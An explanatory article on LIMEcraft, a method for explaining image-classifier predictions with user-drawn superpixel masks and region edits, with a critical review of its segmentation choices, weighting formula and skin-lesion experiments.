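# LIMEcraft: explaining image classifiers with regions chosen by the user

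## How LIME explains an image, and why it struggles with medical images

LIMEcraft is a method for explaining single predictions of image classifiers, with a browser tool built around it. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, such as different kinds of skin lesion. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one photograph scored 0.90 for melanoma. An older technique called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead hides parts of the picture and records how the score changes. LIMEcraft also does this, but it lets a person outline the parts and then edit them to see how the classifier responds.

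Three researchers in Warsaw made LIMEcraft. Weronika Hryniewska (now Hryniewska-Guzik) proposed the method in her doctoral research at Warsaw University of Technology, supervised by Przemysław Biecek. Adrianna Grudzień helped implement it, and Biecek helped conceive it, supervised the project and obtained the funding. According to a referee's report on the thesis, Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), *Recenzja Rozprawy Doktorskiej*, Hryniewska declared a 60% share of the paper, including the tool's front end, the experiments and the user study.

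Citations to *LIMEcraft* may give the year as 2021, 2022 or 2024, but they all refer to the same paper. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek posted it as a preprint on 15 November 2021 and revised it in April 2022. The journal *Machine Learning* accepted it on 26 May 2022 and published it in volume 113, which is dated 2024.

### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining any classifier without access to its internals. "Local" means that each explanation covers one prediction and may not hold for others.

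LIME first segments an image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that it hides or shows together. Single pixels would work poorly because even a small photograph has tens of thousands of them, and hiding one rarely changes the classifier's score.

By default, LIME divides the image with an algorithm called quick shift. *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008) introduced it as a general method for grouping data points. Applied to an image, quick shift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and estimates how crowded the space around each point is. It then links each pixel to the nearest one in a more crowded spot. These links form a tree, as described in *Quick shift superpixels*, a tutorial for the open-source vision library VLFeat. Cutting the links that exceed a chosen length breaks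 the tree into pieces, and each piece is a superpixel.

LIMEcraft uses k-means clustering instead. The user chooses the number of pieces, k, directly, whereas in quick shift the threshold determines it indirectly. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every pixel to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. According to the documentation of scikit-image, a Python library for image processing, k-means on colour and position together is closely related to quick shift. Both algorithms group pixels only by how close they are in colour and position, so neither can recognise a lung or a mole.

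Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the remaining steps with the software's default settings. LIME makes 1,000 perturbed images, copies of the original in which some superpixels are missing. For each copy it tosses a fair coin per superpixel to decide whether to hide it, so a typical copy lacks about half of the picture. Hiding a superpixel means painting it in its own average colour; Ribeiro and colleagues painted it grey. The classifier scores every copy for the category in question. LIME then fits a surrogate model, a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are visible. The fit chooses the coefficients β that make this quantity as small as possible:

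Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- yᵢ is the classifier's score for perturbed image i.
- zᵢⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible in perturbed image i, and 0 if it is hidden.
- βⱼ is the weight of superpixel j, the number that LIME reports as its importance. β₀ is a constant, the predicted score with everything hidden.
- πᵢ is the influence of perturbed image i on the fit, larger for copies that resemble the original.
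- λ‖β‖² is a penalty on large coefficients, with λ = 1 by default.

The expression in brackets is the surrogate model's error on one copy, so the procedure is ordinary curve fitting with some copies weighted more than others. A copy's weight depends only on h, the share of its superpixels that are hidden: πᵢ = exp(−(1 − √(1 − h))² / 2ν²), where ν is 0.25 by default. The weight is 0.87 with a quarter of the superpixels hidden, 0.50 with half hidden, and 0.14 with three quarters hidden. The penalty matters little when there are 1,000 copies and around 100 superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui omit it from their analysis.

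Finally, LIME shows the user the original image with a transparent overlay. Superpixels with the largest positive weights are green, meaning that showing them raised the score for the category, and those with the largest negative weights are red, meaning that showing them lowered it.

Such a picture can help people notice a classifier's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it called almost anything in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who knew some machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The increase from 12 to 25 is large, but the explanations may not account for the whole change, because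 the students answered the same questions twice and no comparison group took a second look without explanations.

### What the segmentation decides

The snow could only show up in the overlay because the segmentation had kept enough of it apart from the animal. An invented example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of skin a score of 0.90 for melanoma. The photograph contains a lesion and, lying across the skin nearby, a hair. Hiding them in every combination gives four scores:

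| Lesion | Hair | Score for melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 |
| hidden | visible | 0.30 |
| visible | hidden | 0.85 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.25 |

If the lesion and the hair are separate superpixels, the linear fit is exact, ignoring the small penalty. The lesion has a weight of 0.60, the hair has a weight of 0.05, and the constant is 0.25. A dermatologist would be content with this explanation because the score depends on the lesion and hardly at all on the hair.

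If the segmentation puts the lesion and the hair in one superpixel, LIME can only hide them together, so the two middle rows of the table never occur. The classifier scores 0.90 with the superpixel visible and 0.25 with it hidden, which gives a joint weight of 0.65. A classifier with the two weights swapped, which relied almost entirely on the hair, would produce the same 0.65 and the same green patch. More perturbed images would not help, because with this segmentation none of them can show the lesion without the hair.

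Cutting a region too finely causes a different problem. Garreau and Mardaoui studied an artificial detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the whole shape lay inside one superpixel, that superpixel had a weight of about 1. When the shape was spread over p superpixels, each had a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), or a half for two superpixels and an eighth for four.

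If every perturbed image counts equally, a superpixel's weight is twice the difference between the average score when it is visible and the average score overall. If the classifier scores 1 when all p pieces of the shape are visible and 0 otherwise, the average score is 1/2^p overall and 1/2^(p−1) when a given piece is visible. Each piece therefore has a weight of 1/2^(p−1). Four pieces have a total weight of only 1/2, whereas the shape would have a weight of 1 as a single superpixel. Real classifiers are seldom so all-or-nothing, and for a purely additive one the weights of the pieces would add up to the weight of the whole shape, but a lesion split into many superpixels can look less important than it is.

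LIME's explanation can be wrong even when the superpixel borders are well placed. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a superpixel can have a weight near zero, even though the classifier depends on it, when the replacement colour is close to the original. For example, if an evenly brown mole exactly fills its superpixel, painting it in its average colour barely changes the image.

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of segmentation algorithm affects LIME's explanations of biological images. They ran LIME with quick shift and three other algorithms, and compared the regions LIME found relevant with regions a person had marked. The results varied strongly between algorithms, and quick shift, the default, agreed least with the human reference. Agreement with a person doesn't measure faithfulness to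 the classifier, which may rely on something no person would mark. The variation is more telling because it shows that the explanation can change with the segmentation even when the classifier stays the same.

### Three complaints from medical imaging

Hryniewska and Biecek had seen the problem in published work before they built LIMEcraft. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2020; published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2021) reviews 25 studies that used neural networks to detect or grade COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans and that gave some explanation of their results. Two of the co-authors were from a radiology department.

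Three of the 25 studies used LIME, and in two of those the reviewers found large superpixels that contained both lung tissue and chest wall. COVID-19 lesions do not lie outside the lungs, so the review's checklist includes the question of whether every area marked as important is inside them. A green superpixel that crosses the border doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the model used the lung tissue or the chest wall. The same problem arises when a superpixel contains both lesion and hair. Radiologists had validated the explanations in only three of the 25 studies, so there were few chances for anyone to notice the problem.

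In the LIMEcraft paper, Hryniewska and colleagues make three complaints about LIME. The most basic is that it segments an image without regard to what the parts mean. Quick shift works well where an object has a sharp edge in colour or brightness, but many medical images lack one. Different organs can have nearly the same brightness on an X-ray, and a skin lesion may fade gradually into the skin around it or contain several colours. The paper shows a lesion of varied colour where some superpixels mix it with unchanged skin. In another image, LIME found the outline of a lesion with sharp borders but divided it into only two parts, while cutting the surrounding skin into much smaller ones, so the region a doctor cares about had the least detail. These are a few pictures the researchers chose themselves, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Outside medicine, the paper mentions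 zebra stripes and objects half hidden behind others as difficult cases.

Their second complaint is that LIME marks a location without showing why it matters. A green patch over a mole could mean that the classifier responds to the mole's colour, outline or size, and a doctor would judge those classifiers differently. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2016, using the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express it. Better borders would not solve this problem, so LIMEcraft also lets the user edit the region.

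The third complaint is that LIME's explanations are sensitive to noise. Slight graininess that a doctor would not see or would consider irrelevant can shift the borders that quick shift draws and change the sizes of the superpixels, which also changes the green and red areas. Hryniewska and colleagues attribute this to the fully automatic segmentation. They argue that an outline drawn by a person would keep at least some borders fixed, though they do not claim that this would solve the problem completely.

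LIME's explanations can vary even when the image and the segmentation stay the same. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME on one picture with two different random seeds, which determine which superpixels are hidden in each copy. Each run used 16,384 perturbed images, yet the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the influence term πᵢ, which in their version of the formula is so small for most copies that the penalty outweighs the data. With 20 superpixels, a copy with half of them hidden has an influence of about 10⁻⁷⁰. In Garreau and Mardaoui's version, the same copy has an influence of 0.50, so how much this affects ordinary users may depend on which formula their software uses. Drawing regions by hand doesn't remove the randomness under either formula.

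## Marking the region and computing the explanation

LIMEcraft asks the user for two decisions that LIME makes automatically: where the important borders run, and how finely to divide the image on each side of them. The rest is close to ordinary LIME. The paper sets out the procedure in pseudocode as Algorithm 1, which also has a place for optional edits to the image. Without them, it runs as follows:

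1. The user draws a mask on the image or uploads one.
2. The user chooses how many superpixels to have inside the mask and how many outside.
3. K-means clustering divides the two parts separately.
4. The program makes perturbed images by hiding superpixels at random, and the classifier scores each one.
5. The program fits the surrogate model to those scores.
6. The user reads the result from a green and red overlay.

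Hryniewska and colleagues describe the *LIMEcraft* interface as suitable for people who cannot program. That may be true of the browser page, but according to the README in the public repository, setting it up requires downloading the code, installing Python libraries and running a notebook. To explain a different classifier, the user puts its file in the code folder and selects it in the notebook. Most doctors would probably need a technical colleague for this.

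### Where the mask comes from

The simplest way to make a mask is to draw an irregular outline with the mouse. K-means then runs separately inside and outside the outline, so no superpixel can cross it. An outline around a mole separates the mole from a hair on the skin nearby, but a hair that lies across the mole needs its own outline.

A user can also upload a mask made by someone else. Some medical datasets include lesion outlines, and Hryniewska and colleagues describe how developers could use them to check a classifier of lung lesions. The developers would train the network on images labelled only with lesion names, then test it on a second dataset that also records lesion locations. Loading those locations as masks would show whether the lesions matter to the prediction. The paper gives no results for this check, so it is only a proposal.

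The mask could also come from a heat map made by Grad-CAM, a method that uses a neural network's internals to estimate which areas of an image raised the score for a category. This saves drawing by hand, but Grad-CAM, unlike LIME, needs access to those internals. Someone must also decide how high an area's heat-map value has to be for the mask to include it. If Grad-CAM misses something the classifier relies on, the mask will not isolate it, and LIMEcraft may miss it too.

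### How many superpixels to use

LIMEcraft suggests how many superpixels to use inside and outside the mask so that they are all about the same size. The suggested number inside is the total multiplied by the share of the image that the mask covers. Suppose a mask covers a quarter of a 224 × 224 image (50,176 pixels) and the total is 40 superpixels. The default is then 10 superpixels inside and 30 outside, each of about 1,254 pixels. If the user asks for 20 inside, those shrink to about 627 pixels each and the ones outside stay the same.

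Hryniewska and colleagues suggest raising the number of superpixels inside the marked region when the object has small details and the background varies little. A single superpixel over a whole mole can show that the mole matters, but not whether the classifier relies on its dark rim or its centre. The default can be too coarse to distinguish them. With 40 superpixels in total, a lesion that covers 2.5% of the image gets only one.

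Finer detail has drawbacks, however. With any segmentation, an object tends to look less important when it is divided than when it is whole. Another problem arises when superpixels differ in size, because LIME gives a perturbed image less weight the more superpixels it lacks, regardless of how many pixels they contain. If the marked region covers a quarter of the picture but contains 20 of its 50 superpixels, hiding the region removes 40% of the superpixels. Under LIME's default settings, the resulting image gets a weight of 0.67, whereas the same image would get 0.87 if the region contained only a quarter of the superpixels.

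A large number of superpixels also makes the perturbed images less informative. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, traced this to LIME's method of deciding whether to hide each superpixel, which is equivalent to a coin toss. The more superpixels there are, the closer the share kept tends to be to a half. With 10 superpixels, about one perturbed image in 18 keeps at least 80% of them. With 40, about one in 11,000 does, so a run of 1,000 perturbed images will usually contain none. LIME is supposed to describe how the classifier behaves near the original image, yet almost all its evidence comes from images with about half the superpixels missing.

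For some pictures, the classifier's score drops close to zero whenever half the image is missing, so nearly every copy gets about the same score. The surrogate model then has little variation to fit, its weights come out small and nearly equal, and the explanation barely distinguishes between regions. Rashid and colleagues show this with a photograph that a classifier labelled as a hyena with 99.46% probability. With 50 superpixels, the explanation still singled out some regions, but it became increasingly unclear as they raised the number to 200.

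They then ran LIME ten times at each of four settings, from 50 to 200 superpixels, on 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Some photographs again had nearly uniform weights, and these were the ones whose copies covered only a narrow range of scores. To fix this, they draw a new probability between 0 and 1 for each copy and keep each superpixel visible with that probability instead of one half. The copies then range from almost empty to almost complete, and a correction factor in the fit compensates for the changed mix. This gave a wider range of scores and more distinct weights. Where ordinary LIME already had enough variation, the two methods gave similar explanations.

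Rashid and colleagues did not test LIMEcraft, but it also hides superpixels at random, and the same arithmetic applies with a mask. LIMEcraft does let the user limit the problem. Someone who wants 20 superpixels inside the mask can reduce the number outside to 20, which keeps the total at 40. The background superpixels then grow to about 1,882 pixels each, which is a small loss if the background is plain skin.

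The borders inside the mask may also change from one run to the next, because K-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres and different starting centres can produce different divisions. The user's outline stays fixed, but the weights of the pieces inside it can change along with their borders. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but does not make its division the right one. It is safer to repeat the clustering with several seeds and trust only the findings that hold across them.

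### What a hidden region still reveals

A superpixel painted in one flat colour to hide its content still has an outline, which can be informative. For example, in *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple ways of filling hidden superpixels in a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the superpixel's own average colour and the average colour of its neighbours. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of them.

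Filling a region with a flat color can leave its outline visible, which matters more when the outline was carefully drawn by hand than when it was generated automatically. Dermatologists look at the border of a mole, and a classifier may have learned to do the same. If the user traces an irregular mole accurately and the program fills it with flat brown, the classifier can still use the irregular border. The score may then barely fall, which makes the mole seem unimportant. The risk is greatest when the whole mole is one superpixel, because half of all copies then contain the complete silhouette. With ten superpixels inside the mask, only one copy in 1,024 hides them all at once, although a patchwork of flat pieces can still resemble a mole.

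Lindl and colleagues replaced the flat fill with inpainting, in which a second neural network fills the hidden area with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. In one photograph, the superpixels did not quite cover three rose hips, and the network used the leftover edges to reconstruct the rose hips. Widening the hidden area by a few pixels prevented this. A LIMEcraft user could similarly draw slightly outside the lesion's visible edge, though the region would then include some healthy skin.

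On 100 ImageNet photographs, inpainting with a three-pixel margin had a mean score of −1.816 on a measure of how well an explanation locates the area the classifier needs, where lower is better. Ordinary LIME scored −1.625, so the gain is modest. With a five-pixel margin, repeated runs agreed slightly less than LIME's did, at 0.852 against 0.889 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. An explanation also took about 12 seconds instead of four. The inpainting network was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so these results don't show whether it can fill in skin or lung tissue convincingly, and a bad fill could itself change the prediction.

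### A puzzle in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode in *LIMEcraft* differs from LIME in an important way, which is how it measures the distance between a perturbed image and the original. LIME compares which superpixels are visible. Algorithm 1, as printed, compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. Read literally, this gives a perturbed image more influence the closer its score is to the original's.

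Suppose a lesion consists of two of an image's 40 superpixels. The classifier gives a melanoma score of 0.90 when at least one of them is visible and 0.10 when neither is, regardless of the rest of the image. About a quarter of the perturbed copies of the image lack both superpixels. LIME's weighting rule gives those copies nearly as much influence as the others, and each of the two superpixels gets a weight of about 0.4 in the explanation.

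Putting the difference in predictions, 0.8, into the same formula with the same width of 0.25 gives the copies without the lesion an influence of exp(−0.8² / (2 × 0.25²)), or about 0.006, while every other copy has an influence of 1. The only copies in which hiding the lesion made a difference therefore barely affect the fit. Each half ends up with a weight of about 0.01, and the user would conclude that the lesion hardly affects the classifier's prediction. The choice of distance would barely matter for a classifier in which each superpixel added a fixed amount to the score, because a linear formula would fit every copy.

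The printed line may well be a mistake. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) also describes LIME's distance as closeness between predicted outputs, but the formula printed next to that description compares which superpixels are visible. LIMEcraft's README does not specify the distance, and the pseudocode alone is not enough to establish how the tool computes its weights, so it is worth checking the distance function in the code before relying on them.

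### Reading the overlay

LIMEcraft colours superpixels green or red, with the same meanings as in LIME, and leaves neutral ones uncoloured. It also reports how much of the whole image is green, red or neutral. Hryniewska and colleagues suggest these figures help when superpixels differ in size.

The area shares are easy to misread because they measure how far an effect extends, not how strong it is. A large patch of skin with a weight of 0.01 would add more to the green share than a small mole with a weight of 0.60. To judge a marked region as a whole, it is better to look at the weights or to rerun the method with the region as a single superpixel.

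### Other ways to correct a segmentation

LIME users already have some control over how an image is divided, although Hryniewska and colleagues contrast their tool with LIME's fully automatic selection of superpixels in *LIMEcraft*. Quick shift is only LIME's default, and users can choose another algorithm from scikit-image, according to XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. Schallner and colleagues had already compared four algorithms within LIME in 2019. The version of LIME in Xplique, a separate software library, accepts any function the user writes for dividing the image, and that function could return borders drawn by hand. LIMEcraft's drawing tool makes hand-drawn borders available to people who cannot write Python, such as a doctor who sees a bad border and wants to correct it.

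Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues pursued the same goal differently in *ExpLIMEable*, a tool built for a classifier of brain tumours on MRI scans. Users can switch between four segmentation algorithms and adjust each with sliders, but the researchers describe no way to draw a border. A user can therefore look for a setting that follows the tumour, but cannot fix one wrong edge. The researchers tentatively conclude that LIME seems more robust when a single large superpixel contains the whole tumour than when several small ones divide it. That fits the argument for a coarse mask, but it comes from an illustrative user scenario, without a quantitative measure or a user study. Users who try many settings may also stop at the first explanation that looks right, a risk LIMEcraft shares.

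More recent methods try to find meaningful regions automatically. Knab and colleagues' DSEG-LIME replaces quick shift with Segment Anything, a neural network trained to outline many kinds of objects. DSEG-LIME arranges the outlines in a hierarchy, so that a car contains its doors and windows. LIME first scores the large objects. If the user wants more detail, the program divides the most important ones into their parts and scores again. A LIMEcraft user can do much the same by hand, starting with one superpixel inside the mask and adding more only if the region matters.

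Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs, adjusting the other algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments. With LIME's standard fitting, DSEG-LIME scored 72 out of 100 and quick shift 33 on a test of whether removing the highlighted regions changes the classifier's decision. DSEG-LIME's highlighted regions were somewhat larger, which probably explains part of the gap. In a separate study, 87 people recruited online rated explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16 and quick shift 1.99. People preferred regions that matched whole objects, but their ratings do not measure whether the classifier uses those objects.

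The question remains open for medical images. Knab and colleagues present DSEG-LIME as a method for areas that do not require specialised knowledge, and they warn that it may do worse than traditional segmentation where such knowledge is crucial. A radiologist's outline is most useful for tasks like deciding where a faint lung lesion ends, which is harder than outlining a guitar for a network trained on many objects.

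The clearest evidence that borders can hide a classifier's flaws comes from scanned documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a network to sort scans into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quick shift and SLIC, a common relative of k-means, with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing, and with plain grids. These are some of their results:

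| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Fit of surrogate model (R²) | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick shift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes with 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

Higher is better in every column. Agreement is the correlation between the rankings of regions in repeated runs. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate model reproduces. The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence returns as regions reappear on a blacked-out image, starting with the most important.

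In Telnoff and colleagues' comparison, a grid of 16 equal rectangles gave the most consistent explanations, even though it ignores what is on the page. Text boxes also did well, but adding a fine grid to them made the explanations less consistent than those from SLIC. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation should follow the structure of the document, but much of the gain in stability seems to come from having fewer regions, whether or not their borders are meaningful. In LIMEcraft, a hand-drawn mask with many small superpixels inside it could easily give less stable explanations than a crude mask with few.

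Good borders mattered more for finding a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers exploit these codes. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. They attribute the lower ranks to superpixels that merged the small code with the empty page around it. Because they selected the 15 documents by the text-box ranking, the comparison leaves out any codes that SLIC found and the text boxes missed.

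A LIMEcraft user could isolate such a code by drawing around it, just as a dermatologist could outline a hair or a ruler mark, but the user has to suspect the code first. The text-recognition software drew a box around every piece of writing on the page, including the codes nobody had thought to check.

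## Editing the region to test what the classifier relies on

A LIMEcraft user can investigate why a marked region matters by changing one of its properties, such as colour or size, and getting a new prediction.

### What the user can change

Hryniewska and colleagues built five kinds of edit into the tool:

- Colour: the user raises or lowers the region's red, green and blue values, separately or together. Moving all three together makes the region brighter or darker.
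- Size: a "power" value above 1 enlarges the region, and a value below 1 shrinks it.
- Rotation: the user turns the region by a chosen number of degrees.
- Position: the user shifts the region left, right, up or down.
- Removal: according to LIMEcraft's README, the user removes an object by shifting it away.

Moving or removing a region leaves a gap, which LIMEcraft fills by solving the biharmonic equation, Δ²u = 0. Here u is the brightness of one colour channel, and Δ, the Laplacian, measures how much the brightness at a point differs from the average around it. The solution is a smooth surface that matches the brightness and slope of the surrounding image at the edge of the gap. Along a single line of pixels, it would be a cubic curve. This works well for removing a thin hair from even skin, but it doesn't recreate texture. Removing a large lesion therefore leaves a blurry patch without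 pores or skin lines, and the classifier may respond to that patch.

After an edit, the user gets a table of class probabilities before and after, along with a new overlay for the edited image. The table is more dependable than the overlay because its figures come straight from the classifier, without a surrogate model, so they have none of the randomness or poor fit that can affect LIME's weights. The edit may still change more than the user intended. For example, enlarging a mole also covers some of the skin around it.

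### Deciding what should matter

A change in the score is hard to interpret until someone has decided whether the edit should cause one. For microscope images, Hryniewska and colleagues suggest that the shapes and colours of cells may matter to the classification, while position and rotation should not. The user can then check whether the classifier's score changes as expected.

A classifier is much easier to test with edits that should not change its score. Rotating a photograph of a mole does not change the diagnosis, so a large change in the score is a fault. Recolouring the mole may rightly change the score, but there is no known diagnosis for the edited mole to check the new score against.

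For skin lesions, Hryniewska and colleagues took their expectations from *Towards Domain-Specific Explainable AI* by Stieler, Rabe and Bauer (2021). Stieler's team edited images based on the ABCD rule instead of hiding superpixels as LIME does. Dermatologists use this rule to score a lesion's asymmetry, border, colours and structures. The team altered the border and colours, which should matter to the classifier, and also rotated and shifted the image, which should make no difference. They stated their hypotheses before looking at the results and changed one property at a time, making 50 altered copies in each direction.

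Hryniewska and colleagues also used a MobileNet, a compact neural network. It mostly passed the rotation and shift tests on two photographs that it had classified correctly and confidently. A nevus (an ordinary mole) scored 0.966 originally and averaged 0.931 when rotated and 0.959 when shifted. A melanoma scored 0.972 originally and averaged 0.971 when rotated but 0.907 when shifted, a drop that the researchers judged too large. On two misclassified photographs, with top scores of only 0.502 and 0.540, the predictions fluctuated under rotation and shifting without a clear pattern.

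Even careful predictions about an edit's effect can get the direction wrong. Stieler and colleagues write that an abrupt edge raises a lesion's score under the ABCD rule, but in their experiment they treat a blurred edge as more melanoma-like. When they sharpened the border of the first nevus, the classifier's nevus score fell. They counted this result against their hypothesis, but it fits the rule as they had summarised it.

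### Four tests on one mole

Hryniewska and colleagues tried the edits on a single photograph of a melanocytic nevus. Their MobileNet, which started from a version already trained on ImageNet, sorted skin lesions into seven classes and gave this one 54.79% for nevus. They wanted to know whether the classifier relied on the lesion or on artefacts such as hair. These are the results:

| Edit | Most probable class | Its score | Nevus score |
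|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nevus | 54.79% | 54.79% |
| Colour changed | Benign keratosis | 99.80% | At most 0.20% |
| Region expanded, power 1.4 | Melanoma | 52.86% | About 46.3% |
| Hair removed | Melanoma | 66.36% | 33.54% |
| Shift, 180° rotation and new skin colour | Benign keratosis | 98.82% | At most 1.18% |

The two upper limits hold because the seven scores add up to 100%. The paper gives the fall after expansion as 8.5%, which must mean percentage points, because with a relative fall of 8.5% the nevus and melanoma scores would total more than 100%. In the last test, the shift was 10 pixels right and 10 pixels down in an image 224 pixels wide.

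Every edit changed the most probable class, and two changed it from a harmless mole to a cancer. Hryniewska and colleagues nevertheless write that removing the hair "does not drastically change" the prediction, which is reasonable if the change is measured in odds. Removing the hair lowered the odds of nevus against everything else from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.4, whereas recolouring lowered them by a factor of at least 600. The smaller change was enough to alter the class because this mole started close to the boundary between classes. A photograph that started at 95% for nevus would still have about 89% after the same reduction in odds.

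"Not drastic" is a generous description of a 21-point fall in the nevus score after hair was removed, because hair has no bearing on whether a mole is malignant. This was the only test in which the score clearly should not have changed. Colour may be relevant to the diagnosis, the last test mixed relevant and irrelevant changes, and the experiment did not include rotation or shifting alone, for which Stieler and colleagues' work gives the clearest expectations.

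The missing hair may not have caused the change in score, however. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a collection of skin photographs that the classifier's developers probably used. Hairs were deliberately left in the pictures because doctors see them in practice. A classifier trained on these photographs has processed moles with and without hair, but perhaps never a mole crossed by the smooth, hair-shaped smears that the filling leaves. A simple control would be to remove strips of the same shape from hairless skin nearby. If the score moved just as much, the cause would be the filling and not the missing hair.

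The expansion result is also hard to judge, because a bigger mole in the frame may just be a closer view. HAM10000 includes sets of photographs that show the same lesion at different magnifications. Hryniewska and colleagues treat the expansion as a change of shape, which might matter to a diagnosis. But if the tool enlarges the mole without altering its outline, the diagnosis should stay the same, and the switch to melanoma would be a fault.

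Recolouring had by far the largest effect of the single edits, but it may have produced an image unlike the training data. Tschandl and colleagues corrected photographs with a visible yellow or green hue before releasing the collection, and adjusting the colour channels by hand can easily restore such a tint. The score of 99.80% for benign keratosis might therefore reflect a sensible use of colour, or an erratic response to a colour that was rare in the training data. Changing the colour gradually across plausible skin and mole colours would help to distinguish these explanations better than one large change.

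The combined test worried Hryniewska and colleagues most, and they write that it might be a basis for speculating that the model is biased. But it cannot show which change was responsible for the result. Colour seems the most likely cause, because recolouring alone had also produced benign keratosis with a score near 99%, but that earlier test changed the lesion's colour and the combined test changed the patient's skin colour. The paper also describes the combined test inconsistently, first listing shift, rotation and skin colour, then discussing skin colour, shape and rotation. Testing all eight combinations of three edits, including the original image, would show what each edit does alone and whether some have an effect only together. Stieler and colleagues had explicitly left simultaneous changes for later research.

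A result from one photograph cannot establish bias, because bias is a pattern across many patients, such as a tendency to misdiagnose lesions on darker skin. To show bias, researchers would need to make the same edit to photographs of many lesions, preferably with real photographs of different skin colours for comparison. Hryniewska and colleagues only speculate about bias, and they leave it to a specialist to decide whether a given change should have altered the prediction.

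### How good the classifier was

The classifier was right for 64.6% of images. Guessing at random among seven classes would be right about 14% of the time, but skin datasets are usually far from balanced, so always guessing the most common class could do much better than that.

*LIMEcraft* credits its skin data to K. Mader's page on Kaggle, and the README directs users to a finished skin-cancer model on the same site. The data are probably HAM10000, which has the same number of classes. *Multi-class Skin Cancer Classification Architecture Based on Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) cites another of Mader's Kaggle pages as its source for HAM10000. Tschandl and colleagues count 6,705 nevi among the 10,015 images in HAM10000, or 66.9%. On a test set with that mix, always answering "nevus" would be more than two percentage points more accurate than the classifier.

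The comparison depends on the test set, and Hryniewska and colleagues don't report its class mix or the accuracy for each class. If every class were equally common in the test set, always answering "nevus" would score only 14%, and 64.6% would be a good result. Rebalancing only the training images could also explain a low overall figure, because a classifier trained on a larger share of rare diseases will mislabel more nevi. Overall accuracy can be a poor measure here. Stieler and colleagues' classifier was right for about 82% of its test images, but always answering "nevus" would have been right for about 86%.

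A weak classifier is reasonable to use in a demonstration because it has faults to find, but it makes the skin-lesion results less informative about classifiers that a hospital might use. We should expect erratic answers from a model that is wrong about a third of the time, especially on an image where it gave its top prediction a probability of only 54.79%.

### More realistic edits

Biecek later worked on a method that deals with two of these problems, unrealistic images and several changes at once. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024), the user can still mark a region by hand, but an algorithm chooses the edit. The user names a target class, and a generative neural network repaints the region to make the classifier switch to that class. Everything outside the region stays the same.

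Earlier methods of this type could change the whole picture. One turned a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird, by altering its head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. The combined edit of the mole has the same problem. When Sobieski and colleagues allowed changes only to the head, or only to the body, they could at least attribute the switch to that part.

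Their edited images were also closer to real ones. When zebras were turned into sorrel horses and back, their best setting scored 8.0 on a standard measure of distance from the original photographs, where lower is better. The best earlier method scored 33.1. Some of this gain follows automatically from leaving most of each picture unchanged.

In another test, they paired photographs with random irregular masks to imitate regions drawn by users. The masks covered only 10–20% of the picture, but the algorithm still changed the classifier's prediction 88–97% of the time, depending on the task. If repainting almost any region can change the prediction, a change does not prove that the region was important to the original prediction. How the region had to change is more informative. For a photograph of a cat, for example, tiger colouring on either the paws or the snout was enough to change the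 prediction to "tiger".

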